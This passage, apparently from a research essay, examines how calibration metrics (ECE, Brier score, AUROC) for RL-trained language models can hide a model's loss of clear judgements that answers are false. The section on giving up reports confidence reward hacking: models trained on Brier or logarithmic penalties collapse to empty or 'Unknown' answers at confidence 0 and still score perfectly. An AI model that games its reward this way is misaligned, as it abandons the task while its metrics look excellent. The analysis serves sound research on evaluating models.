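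Researchers can reduce these problems. Wu and colleagues, in their work on behaviourally calibrated training, report a smoothed ECE, which avoids sharp bin edges by averaging over answers with nearby confidences. A larger test set reduces the noise. Neither change solves the main problem, which is that the constant forecaster really is well calibrated, so it must score excellently on any measure of calibration alone.

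Reporting resolution as well would help. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues give the Brier score but do not split it into its parts, and a reader can recover only a rough figure for resolution from the published tables. The split matters most when researchers compare a model before and after training. For example, the probability that the RLVR model assigned to the words of its own answer ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72. But its ECE and Brier score were both 0.36, because the probabilities were far too high. If further training had replaced them with a constant 0.63, both metrics would have improved greatly, with the ECE falling to 0 and the Brier score to 0.233, even though the probabilities would no longer have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

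### The same Brier score with and without recognised falsehoods

Good resolution would not settle the question either, because a model can achieve it without recognising any falsehoods. Two hypothetical models could both be 62 percent accurate and perfectly calibrated. One gives a confidence of 0.78 for half of its answers and 0.46 for the other half, so it never comes close to saying that an answer is wrong. The other gives a confidence of 0 for the 6 in every 100 answers it identifies as certainly false, and 0.66 for the remaining 94. Both have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21, which is also RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA.

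The model with two levels of confidence separates fairly safe answers from those about as likely to be wrong as right. The other model reliably identifies a few false answers but does not distinguish the safe answers among the remaining 94. If training turned the second model into the first, the model would no longer clearly reject any false answers, but neither expected calibration error nor the Brier score would change.

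Telling these models apart requires looking at the confidences themselves. Damani and colleagues published histograms of them to address the suspicion that RLCR had learned to always state its average accuracy as its confidence. RLCR used the whole range from 0 to 1, with a large share between 0.4 and 0.8, and its accuracy rose with its confidence, staying close to the ideal line. The rise in accuracy matters as well as the range, because a model with random confidences would also have a wide histogram, but its accuracy would be the same at every level.

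The histograms show that RLCR is not a constant forecaster on HotpotQA, and the Brier arithmetic is consistent with this. The histograms suggest that RLCR is more like the model with two middling confidence levels than the one that spots a few certain falsehoods, though it also uses low confidences. They don't show why its confidence varies. A question-only forecaster, which states low confidence for hard questions whatever answer it gives, could produce the same wide histogram and the same rise in accuracy with confidence.

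### When giving up improves the score

So far we have assumed that accuracy is fixed. A model that can also choose worse answers can get a good Brier score more easily, because base-rate uncertainty is 0 when every answer is wrong.

When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier penalty alone to a model's whole output, the model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, on HotpotQA and on average over six other datasets. It had no AUROC because it gave no correct answers to compare with the incorrect ones. The researchers think that a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model might reduce this collapse, but they expect the Brier penalty would still push the model towards lower accuracy.

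The logarithmic version of RLCR also collapsed in the toy task of predicting a random draw, where the prompt allowed the model to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. The two versions of RLCR scored as follows:

| Scoring rule | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model that never made a prediction ranks best on both expected calibration error and the Brier score. The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA, where the prompt did not let the model decline to predict.

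Tan and colleagues looked for the problem on ordinary datasets and found that it can be partial, which makes it harder to notice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on their modified version of HotpotQA under several rewards. They classed questions as easy if both relevant paragraphs were present, medium if one was missing, and hard if both were.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
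| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier penalty was doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory of confidence reward hacking predicts. Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

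The results varied widely between datasets. On Big-Math, the doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy, even on the hardest third of problems (31.9 percent, against 32.3 percent with correctness-only training). The near-total collapse on difficult mathematics occurred on DeepMath-103K, where correctness-only training had reached 39 to 53 percent accuracy. A logarithmic score with about a fifth of the weight caused no reward hacking. At that weight, giving up increases the reward only at confidences lower than the model could state. RLCR's reward, which is safe according to the theory, kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

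A collapsed model correctly gives zero confidence to every one of its answers, but this takes no judgement about any claim, because the answers are empty and an empty answer is always marked wrong. On a purely graded view, it still looks like perfect recognition of falsity. The model also keeps submitting these answers, which makes it an extreme case of the model that answers "Sydney" with confidence 0.05.

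Collapse is easy to detect because accuracy falls. Tan and colleagues also report accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average RLCR reward. A fully collapsed model scores 0 on this combined measure. On HotpotQA, RLCR scores about 0.41, RLVR 0.26, and a constant forecaster with RLCR's accuracy 0.39. The combined measure therefore reveals collapse, but it does not widen the gap between RLCR and the constant forecaster.

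### Which changes would show?

A small example compares these cases. A model answers 100 questions, with a 0.8 chance of getting each of the 50 easy ones right and a 0.3 chance for each of the 50 hard ones. At first, its stated confidence matches those chances. The table gives the expected figures for this model and for five ways in which it might change. The ECE figures assume a test large enough to eliminate sampling error.

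| Behaviour | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.8 or 0.3 honestly | 55% | 0 | 0.185 | 0.365 |
| Claims certainty every time | 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| States 0.55 every time | 55% | 0 | 0.248 | 0.303 |
| Gives up on hard questions, with confidence 0 | 40% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gives up on all questions, with confidence 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
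| Same answers and confidences, but relies on claims it rates near 0 | 55% | 0 | 0.185 | 0.365 |

ECE detects only overconfidence. The Brier score can also detect when a model stops distinguishing between its answers, but only if we compare the score with the right baseline and no drop in overconfidence masks the change. When the model gives up on questions, the Brier score improves, and only the fall in accuracy reveals the problem.

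The loss in the last row matters most on the categorical view, but it changes none of the figures. The model still gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a confidence of 0.05, and it still books the hotel in Sydney. The metrics also don't show whether the model would give 0.05 to the statement's denial, because each test question collects only one answer and one confidence value.

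## Would AUROC reveal the loss?

AUROC measures how often a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one, so it comes closest of the usual metrics to measuring whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But a model could lose the sense that a claim is false without AUROC falling, because the metric depends only on the order of the confidences, and the published tests almost always compare answers to different questions.

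### Counting pairs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. It gets 40 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right, and it states a confidence of 0.8 for every easy question and 0.4 for every hard one. Pairing each of its 60 correct answers with each of its 40 incorrect answers gives 2,400 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, 0.5 if the two confidences are equal, and 0 otherwise.

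| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Higher confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | Correct answer | 1,200 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 40 × 10 = 400 | Tie | 200 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 20 × 30 = 600 | Tie | 300 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 20 × 10 = 200 | Incorrect answer | 0 |

The total is 1,700 points out of 2,400, so the AUROC is 0.71.

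Damani and colleagues define AUROC equivalently, using cut-offs. Each cut-off flags every answer below a given confidence level as wrong, which flags some share of the errors and leaves some share of the correct answers unflagged. AUROC summarises how these two shares trade off across all cut-offs. When a model uses only two confidence levels, AUROC is the average of the two shares at a cut-off between them. Here, that cut-off flags 30 of 40 errors (0.75) and leaves 40 of 60 correct answers unflagged (0.67), so AUROC is again 0.71.

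Training can produce something very close to a constant forecaster, whose AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several calibration rewards on mathematics problems from Big-Math, using 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models. Under one method, CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence before reasoning. The 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, among the best in the comparison, but an AUROC of only 0.508. Its Brier score was 0.143, and a constant forecaster with the same accuracy, 82.8 percent, would score 0.142.

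### The right order with the wrong numbers

Suppose the model in the example states 0.95 for easy questions and 0.85 for hard ones. The order of its answers has not changed, so its AUROC is still 0.71. But it no longer rates any answer as more likely false than true, even though most of its answers to hard questions are wrong. Its ECE, however, rises from 0 to 0.30, and its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.31.

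The RLVR model's answer probabilities on HotpotQA are a real example. Their AUROC of 0.72 was slightly above RLCR's 0.69, though the margins of error overlap. However, their ECE of 0.36 implies an average probability of about 0.99. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the words are nearly certain by the time it writes them. The small differences that remain help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but hardly any of the probabilities can be low.

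Rewarding Doubt shows a milder mismatch. Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied it to four further models on TriviaQA. The smallest, Qwen-2.5-3B, ended with the highest AUROC of the four (0.907) and the worst ECE (0.148).

For someone who cares only about catching errors, the order of the confidence scores may be enough. With enough marked answers, a user could discover that answers the overconfident model scores at 0.85 are correct only 40% of the time, and move the cut-off to 0.9, which would catch the same 30 errors as before. However, the user would be supplying the judgement that these answers are probably false, because the model would still assign them a 0.85 probability of being true.

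AUROC can even rise when a model stops making clear rejections. Of the two calibrated models in the discussion of the Brier score, one gives a confidence of 0 to six of every 100 answers, all of them false, and 0.66 to the rest. Its AUROC is only 0.58, because in most pairs of a true and a false answer, both get the same confidence. The other model gives every answer either 0.78 or 0.46, so it never clearly rejects one, but its AUROC is 0.67.

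### A good score without looking at the answer

The model that states 0.8 and 0.4 is a question-only forecaster, since it pays no attention to the answer it gives. Its figures nevertheless resemble RLCR's on HotpotQA:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only forecaster in the example | 60% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

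Damani and colleagues report a 95 percent margin of error of ±0.04 for RLCR's AUROC. These metrics cannot rule out that RLCR works like the forecaster in the example, though the resemblance does not show that it does.

The test collects one answer to each question, so every pair that AUROC counts joins a correct answer to one question with an incorrect answer to another. "Canberra" as the capital of Australia might be compared with a wrong date for a battle, but never with "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Finlay and colleagues sampled three responses per question for their mathematics test, but even then few pairs join answers to the same question. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 78 percent, at most 2,000 of about 1.5 million pairs could do so.

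A higher AUROC would not rule out the loss either. Damani and colleagues test at temperature 0, where a model gives essentially the same answer each time it is asked a question, so whether it answers correctly depends only on the question. A forecaster that predicted exactly which questions the model gets right could have an AUROC of 1 without examining any answers.

This affects how to read Rewarding Doubt's AUROC of 0.859 on TriviaQA. The next-best method in that comparison, which measures how often repeated attempts give the same answer, reached 0.821. The model had to answer from memory, and trivia questions may divide quite sharply into those it knows and those it doesn't. If it got 55 of 60 familiar questions right and 8 of 40 unfamiliar ones, its accuracy would be 63 percent, as in the study, and stating one confidence for every familiar question and a lower one for every unfamiliar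 question would give an AUROC of 0.87. The published figure shows that the model learned a lot about where it goes wrong, but it could have learned this by recognising unfamiliar topics.

RLCR's results suggest that clues in the question matter. Its AUROC is 0.80 on the modified version of HotpotQA, where relevant paragraphs are often missing, compared with 0.69 on the standard test, where they are always present. In one published example from the modified version, the researchers asked for an actor's nationality after removing the supporting paragraphs. The model answered "French" with confidence 0.4, mostly on the grounds that the text gave no direct information, which would be an equally good reason to doubt "Italian".

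By a rough calculation, a forecaster that only counted missing paragraphs would have an AUROC of about 0.70. This uses the accuracies that Tan and colleagues measured for a smaller RLCR model with both paragraphs present, one missing, or both missing, and assumes the three groups are equal in size. Other signs of difficulty, or assessing the answer, could account for the difference between 0.70 and 0.80. Missing evidence may explain the higher AUROC on the modified set, but this is an inference, because the two test sets may differ in other ways and the accuracies come from another model.

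There is also evidence that an RLCR model's stated confidence depends partly on its reasoning or answer, not just on the question. Damani and colleagues had the model write 16 separate analyses of a single solution and measured how much the stated confidence varied. They then sampled 16 complete solutions to the same question. Confidence varied noticeably more across solutions than across analyses of one solution. This greater variation does not by itself show that wrong answers get lower confidence.

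A voting experiment gives better evidence on that point. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and compared choosing by simple majority with weighting each vote by the model's confidence. If the model gave every answer to a question the same confidence, the weights would make no difference. The weighted vote was more accurate on average over seven datasets, so RLCR's confidence must carry some information about which answer to a given question is right. The experiment does not measure how much of the AUROC depends on this information. An answer-swap test, which keeps the question fixed and changes the answer, would give a more direct measure.

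### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues distinguish the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that an answer it has produced is correct. Their training method, CALIBER, has the model state the first before reasoning and the second afterwards. The reward for the first estimate uses the share of 32 attempts at the same problem that succeeded, and the reward for the second uses whether that particular answer was correct.

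The CALIBER paper compares its method with simplified versions of earlier methods, all starting from the same model. Four of these comparisons are most useful here. The CALIBER figures use the confidence stated after answering.

| Method | When the model states confidence | Target in the reward | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 30B | ECE, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | Before reasoning | Success rate on the question | 0.681 | 0.070 | 0.508 | 0.023 |
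| COREA-lite | After answering | Success rate on the question | 0.793 | 0.079 | 0.787 | 0.039 |
| RLCR | After answering | Correctness of this answer | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.807 | 0.029 |
| CALIBER | Before and after | Success rate, then correctness | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.797 | 0.022 |

CoCA-lite states its confidence before it answers, so it must forecast from the question alone. At 7 billion parameters, it still achieved about 70 percent of RLCR's advantage over chance in AUROC, and its ECE was better. At 30 billion parameters, it learned almost nothing about which problems it would fail.

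The COREA-lite result is more surprising. Its reward sets the same target for right and wrong answers to the same question, so it does not directly train the model to rate them differently. Yet the smaller model had a higher AUROC than under RLCR. It may still have used evidence from its answer, because it had access to its own solution, and a clean or muddled solution is a clue to how hard the problem is. AUROC cannot show whether it did. The advantage is also uncertain, because it reversed in the larger model and because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of each training run to report.

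CALIBER's two confidences, taken before and after reasoning, show how much a model learns by attempting a problem. Before reasoning, the smaller model's average confidence was 0.785 on problems it went on to solve and 0.626 on those it got wrong. Afterwards, the averages were 0.835 and 0.545, so a little over half of the final gap was present before the model began reasoning. The larger model's averages started almost level, at 0.936 and 0.912, and ended at 0.868 and 0.646, so nearly all of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones came from working through the problem.

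The change in confidence can reflect a check on the answer itself. One problem says that 196 people caught flu after two rounds of infection and asks how many people each person infected per round. The smaller model began with a confidence of 0.8. It set up the wrong equation, got a solution of about 13.5, checked the whole numbers on either side and found that neither gave 196. It still submitted 14 (the correct answer was 13), but lowered its confidence to 0.3.

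Even after reasoning, both CALIBER models had an average confidence above 0.5 in their wrong answers. This is compatible with good calibration, since most answers given at such confidences may well be right. But a model can have an AUROC of about 0.8 and still rate a typical wrong answer as more likely true than false.

### What a fixed cut-off adds

A fixed cut-off turns confidences into verdicts. If we call every answer with confidence below 0.5 false, the calibrated model in the easy-and-hard example catches 30 of its 40 errors and wrongly flags 20 of its 60 correct answers, while the overconfident version catches no errors. The table adds the two models from the discussion of the Brier score and a stricter cut-off that flags only answers with confidence of 0.05 or less.

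| Confidences stated | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Errors caught below 0.5 | Correct answers flagged below 0.5 | Errors caught at 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 | 30 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| 0.78 and 0.46 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.21 | 27 of 38 | 23 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| 0.66 and 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.21 | 6 of 38 | 0 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

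The cut-off determines what counts as judging an answer false. At 0.5, the model only has to consider the answer more likely wrong than right, and the model with the worst AUROC does poorly. A cut-off of 0.05 is closer to outright rejection, and only that same model catches any errors. Reporting catches and false alarms at both cut-offs, before and after training, would reveal a loss of clear rejections that averages can hide. The main metrics for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt do not include these counts. The histograms and accuracy curves that Damani and colleagues published provide most of the information needed to calculate them, since the number of errors in each confidence band can be worked out from the number of answers and their accuracy.

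A cut-off does not solve the problem of the question-only forecaster. The model that states 0.8 and 0.4 flags every answer to a hard question, so it catches its 30 errors but also flags 20 correct answers. If questions about capitals were hard for it, it would flag "Canberra" as well as "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) directly asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for verdicts on its own answers, without training it further. The model answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions with 75.5 percent accuracy and stated its confidence in each answer. In a separate step, it was shown each answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.13, both better than RLVR's figures on HotpotQA. In the yes-or-no step, it accepted 98 percent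 of its correct answers but also 68 percent of its incorrect ones, so it caught only about a third of its errors.

The model's stated confidence only partly predicted its verdicts. Among the incorrect answers, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.737. If the model had rejected exactly those answers below some fixed confidence, as a simple version of the Lockean thesis would suggest, the AUROC would have been 1. A Lockean could reply that the stated number is only a rough report of the model's real confidence. Even so, someone with only the stated numbers would often have been wrong about which answers the model would reject.

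Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure its confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On TriviaQA, the system looked up documents only when this confidence fell below a threshold, and it achieved 95 percent of the available gain in accuracy with 58 percent of the possible look-ups. This is a useful practical test, but it does not show how many wrong answers the threshold missed. A forecaster that sees only the question could also do well at deciding when to look something up, because hard questions are the most likely to need it.

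Xie and colleagues' results also show how a model's metrics could improve while it makes fewer clear rejections. Across five open models, they found that confidence tended to fall towards 0 where accuracy was low and jump to nearly 1 once accuracy passed some level, which they attribute to reinforcement learning pushing probabilities to extremes. Further supervised training of Qwen3-4B raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Such training should move many extreme confidences towards the middle, including some near 0. If those near-zero confidences were unjustified, this is an improvement under the graded view. But a strict cut-off might then catch fewer errors.

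Other studies use a measure that also covers all cut-offs but gives more weight to errors. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports the area under the precision–recall curve for incorrect answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Precision matters to a user because it depends on how common errors are. In the example, a cut-off that catches three quarters of errors and flags a third of correct answers gives 30 true alarms and 20 false ones. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, it would give about 4 true alarms and 32 false ones, but the AUROC would be the same.

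The area under the precision-recall curve for incorrect answers is hard to compare between models with different error rates, because a random ordering scores roughly the share of answers that are wrong. Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a model of the same size fine-tuned on long reasoning examples, using competition mathematics. The fine-tuned model had a higher AUROC (0.813 against 0.695) but a lower area for incorrect answers (0.753 against 0.959). The researchers suggest that its errors had become harder to separate by confidence. However, 34 percent of its answers were wrong, against 90 percent for the ordinary model, so it separated its errors much better relative to a random ordering.

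Zeng and colleagues also report a more worrying result, from counting how often models declined to answer two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times. Skywork-32B, a reasoning model from the same family whose training also included reinforcement learning, declined 63 times. Yet on SimpleQA both models had an AUROC of 0.615, and their ECEs were 0.623 and 0.624. On FreshQA, Skywork had a higher AUROC (0.789 against 0.732) and almost the same ECE.

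Zeng and colleagues calculated these figures only from the questions each model attempted, so the two models' figures come from different sets of questions. Neither model had calibration-reward training, Skywork does not descend directly from the other model, and saying "I don't know" is not the same as judging a claim false. But declining to answer is an all-or-nothing act of the kind that matters on the categorical view. One of these two closely related models had almost stopped doing it, and neither AUROC nor ECE revealed this.

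## What does transfer to new datasets show?

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can learn its average accuracy on its training dataset, but it cannot learn from that training how often it will be right on a new dataset. Accurate confidence estimates on new datasets would therefore be better evidence that a model assesses its own answers. Several research groups have reported such results and concluded that their models learned a general skill.

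Damani and colleagues took the RLCR model they had trained on HotpotQA and tested it on six other datasets without further training. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test recall of facts, and SimpleQA's are obscure. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GPQA has multiple-choice science questions written by experts. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder mathematics. On average, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68, a Brier score of 0.21 and an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.50, 0.46 and 0.46 for RLVR. RLCR was also slightly more accurate, at 56.2 percent against 53.9 percent.

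RLCR is clearly better than RLVR on the new datasets. Its AUROC is almost the same as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its ECE is seven times as high as the 0.03 it had there. An average over six very different datasets can also hide large differences between them.

### The six datasets one by one

The last column of this table gives p(1 − p), the Brier score of a forecaster that always states RLCR's accuracy p on that dataset as its confidence.

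| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
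| Average | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

RLCR beats the constant forecaster only on TriviaQA. It ties on MATH-500 and loses on the other four.

This comparison is strict, because RLCR had no access to its accuracy on each dataset. A fairer baseline states the same confidence on all six datasets. The best such baseline states the average accuracy, 0.562, and gets a Brier score of 0.246. Always stating 0.5 requires no information about accuracy and scores exactly 0.25, since the squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. RLCR's score of 0.21 is better than both.

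But a model could beat a single constant without assessing any answers, just by distinguishing questions that look like SimpleQA's, which it usually gets wrong, from those that look like CommonsenseQA's, which it usually gets right. A forecaster that did this perfectly would score 0.17 (the table's bottom row). RLCR improves on the single constant by less than half as much as that forecaster would.

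This objection doesn't apply to AUROC, because the researchers calculated it within each dataset before averaging. RLCR's confidence helps separate right from wrong answers on four of the datasets, where its AUROC is between 0.72 and 0.74. Its AUROC is only 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on GPQA, and the GPQA figure has a margin of error of 0.05, so it may be no better than chance. SimpleQA and GPQA are two of the three datasets on which most of the model's answers were wrong, where recognising a false answer would be most useful.

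ECE is lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy is close to the 62 percent that the model achieved on HotpotQA, and highest on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy is furthest from that level. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than ECE, so it was at most 0.46 on SimpleQA and at least 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. The model was therefore more confident on the dataset where it was more accurate. But if it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence differed by only about 15 points between the two, while its accuracy differed by 79.

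A forecaster that carried over 0.62 from HotpotQA as its confidence in every answer would have an average ECE of 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. On this evidence, calibration transferred poorly, but some ability to rank answers did transfer. On MATH-500, the model ranked its answers well, but its confidence was far enough from its accuracy to cancel the benefit, leaving its Brier score level with the constant forecaster's.

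In one published example from SimpleQA, the question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with full confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with a confidence of 0.25, and its analysis included a remark that this was not a well-known name in oceanography. That confidence is much better than full confidence, and the remark concerns the answer itself as well as the question. However, 0.25 is still about twice the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, and the model submitted the name despite its doubts.

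Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidences in rival answers to the same question. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around the ideal of 1. On the new datasets they plotted, its totals tended to exceed 1, though by less than RLVR's did. So the model was worse at recognising that one answer excludes another outside its training domain.

### Why RLCR might transfer at all

The researchers suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than a separate classifier. The model reasons about its uncertainty in writing before it states a numerical confidence. Its accuracy changes during training, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence, which may make its calibration more robust. And a single model can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and to assess the solution.

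They tested the first of these by telling the trained model to skip its written analysis. This raised the Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.23 on HotpotQA, but from 0.21 to 0.26 on the six new datasets, slightly worse than always stating a confidence of 0.5. The analysis therefore seems to matter more on unfamiliar questions, although the instruction also made the model depart from the format it was trained on. Writing an analysis was not enough to produce a low Brier score, since an RLVR model that wrote one still scored 0.41 on the new datasets.

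Training the answer together with the confidence may help too. The model that received a Brier penalty only on its analysis and confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 and a Brier score of 0.27 on the new datasets. RLCR with a logarithmic score did almost as well as standard RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.22.

### Calibration by coincidence

On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model appears much better calibrated than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.09 against 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.09 against 0.17. But its AUROC is 0.50, so its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It looks well calibrated because its confidence is always near 100 percent and it is right 91 percent of the time on this dataset. Damani and colleagues call the good calibration a spurious correlation. The untrained base model benefited in the same way, with an ECE of 0.00 on CommonsenseQA but 0.81 on SimpleQA.

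A method that always reports low confidence can also score well on calibration by luck. The table shows ECE for RLCR, RLVR and three ways of estimating the RLVR model's confidence from outside. Two of these are separate classifiers, identical except that one was trained with a logarithmic penalty and the other with a Brier penalty.

| Method | HotpotQA | SimpleQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Average of all six new datasets |
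|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic classifier | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Brier classifier | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The Brier classifier is well calibrated on SimpleQA, where its ECE is 0.06 compared with RLCR's 0.34, but poorly calibrated on GSM8K, where its ECE is 0.63. The RLVR model solves 80 percent of the GSM8K problems, yet the classifier's Brier score there, 0.55, is about what a forecaster would get by stating 0.17 for every solution. On SimpleQA the classifier's average confidence was at most 0.18. It seems to have given similarly low confidence on both datasets, which was appropriate for obscure trivia but far too low for school arithmetic. The logarithmic classifier showed the opposite pattern, with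 better calibration on GSM8K than on SimpleQA.

The two classifiers were almost equally well calibrated on HotpotQA, so their calibration there did not indicate how differently they would behave on other datasets. Someone who tested transfer on only one dataset would have chosen the Brier classifier if they used SimpleQA and rejected it if they used GSM8K.

RLCR does not have the lowest ECE on any of the three new datasets in the table, but its worst ECE across all six datasets is 0.34, while each of the other methods exceeds 0.6 on at least one. Avoiding very high ECE is useful in practice, but a model could also do this by keeping its confidence near the middle of the scale, where it would never be very far from a dataset's accuracy. RLCR's AUROC shows that it does more than keep its confidence near the middle.

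### The right reasoning and the wrong answer

Damani and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to five datasets of mostly non-mathematical questions. SFT+RLCR, their version of RLCR with a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) warm-up on DeepSeek-R1's analyses, had the best confidence figures of any method. But its accuracy fell below even the untrained base model's 47.8 percent.

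| Model trained on mathematics | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SFT+RLCR | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| SFT+RLCR with an extra line in the prompt | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. It had trained only on problems with numerical answers, and it apparently kept supplying numbers when the question had nothing to do with mathematics. Before reading the responses, the researchers had suspected that the warm-up had caused the model to lose earlier knowledge.

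Accuracy rose from 43.8 to 49.8 percent after one line was added to the prompt, telling the model to be careful about its answer and not to put arbitrary numbers there. The model already had most of the knowledge it had seemed to lack.

When the model's answers improved, all three of its confidence statistics got slightly worse. Part of this may be coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, ordinary RLCR was 90.1 percent accurate with an ECE of 0.34, and SFT+RLCR was 77.6 percent accurate with an ECE of 0.25. These figures fit an average confidence of a little over 0.5 for both models. If that is right, SFT+RLCR was better calibrated on this dataset mainly because its lower accuracy was closer to its average confidence.

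The higher AUROC needs another explanation. The warm-up probably taught the model to assess its solutions better, since AUROC also improved on mathematics. The model may also have given its stray numbers low confidence, which would have made those errors easy to rank below its correct answers. Judged by AUROC alone, that would be a success, even though the model had already worked out the right answer and then submitted something else. The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, but people had to read the responses to find out what.

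### Rewarding Doubt on new questions

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained model on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a dataset of multiple-choice medical questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 on TriviaQA to 0.64 on CommonsenseQA and 0.66 on MedQA, so it lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Both scores were still higher than the model's scores before training, which were 0.54 on CommonsenseQA and 0.51 on MedQA.

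The ECE figures are less informative. Training lowered ECE from 0.45 to 0.11 on MedQA, but on CommonsenseQA it was 0.28 before and 0.29 after. The model answered 52 percent of the MedQA questions and 72 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. If a forecaster had learned on TriviaQA to give every answer a confidence of 6 out of 10, and had kept doing so on the new datasets, its ECE would have been 0.08 on MedQA and 0.12 on CommonsenseQA, both lower than the trained model's.

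The probe that rivalled Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA did worse on the new datasets, with its AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.54 on CommonsenseQA and 0.55 on MedQA. The researchers also tested a change of format instead of subject. They took a model trained to rate a single answer and had it rate each of several answers to a QAMPARI question. Its AUROC was 0.66 and its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.60 and 0.53 for the untrained model. A model trained on the multiple-answer task itself did better on both measures.

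### Transfer results from 2026

More recent studies have tried other combinations of training and test data. The table lists their results alongside the earlier ones and gives each statistic first for the training domain, then for the new questions.

| Study and method | Training data | New questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
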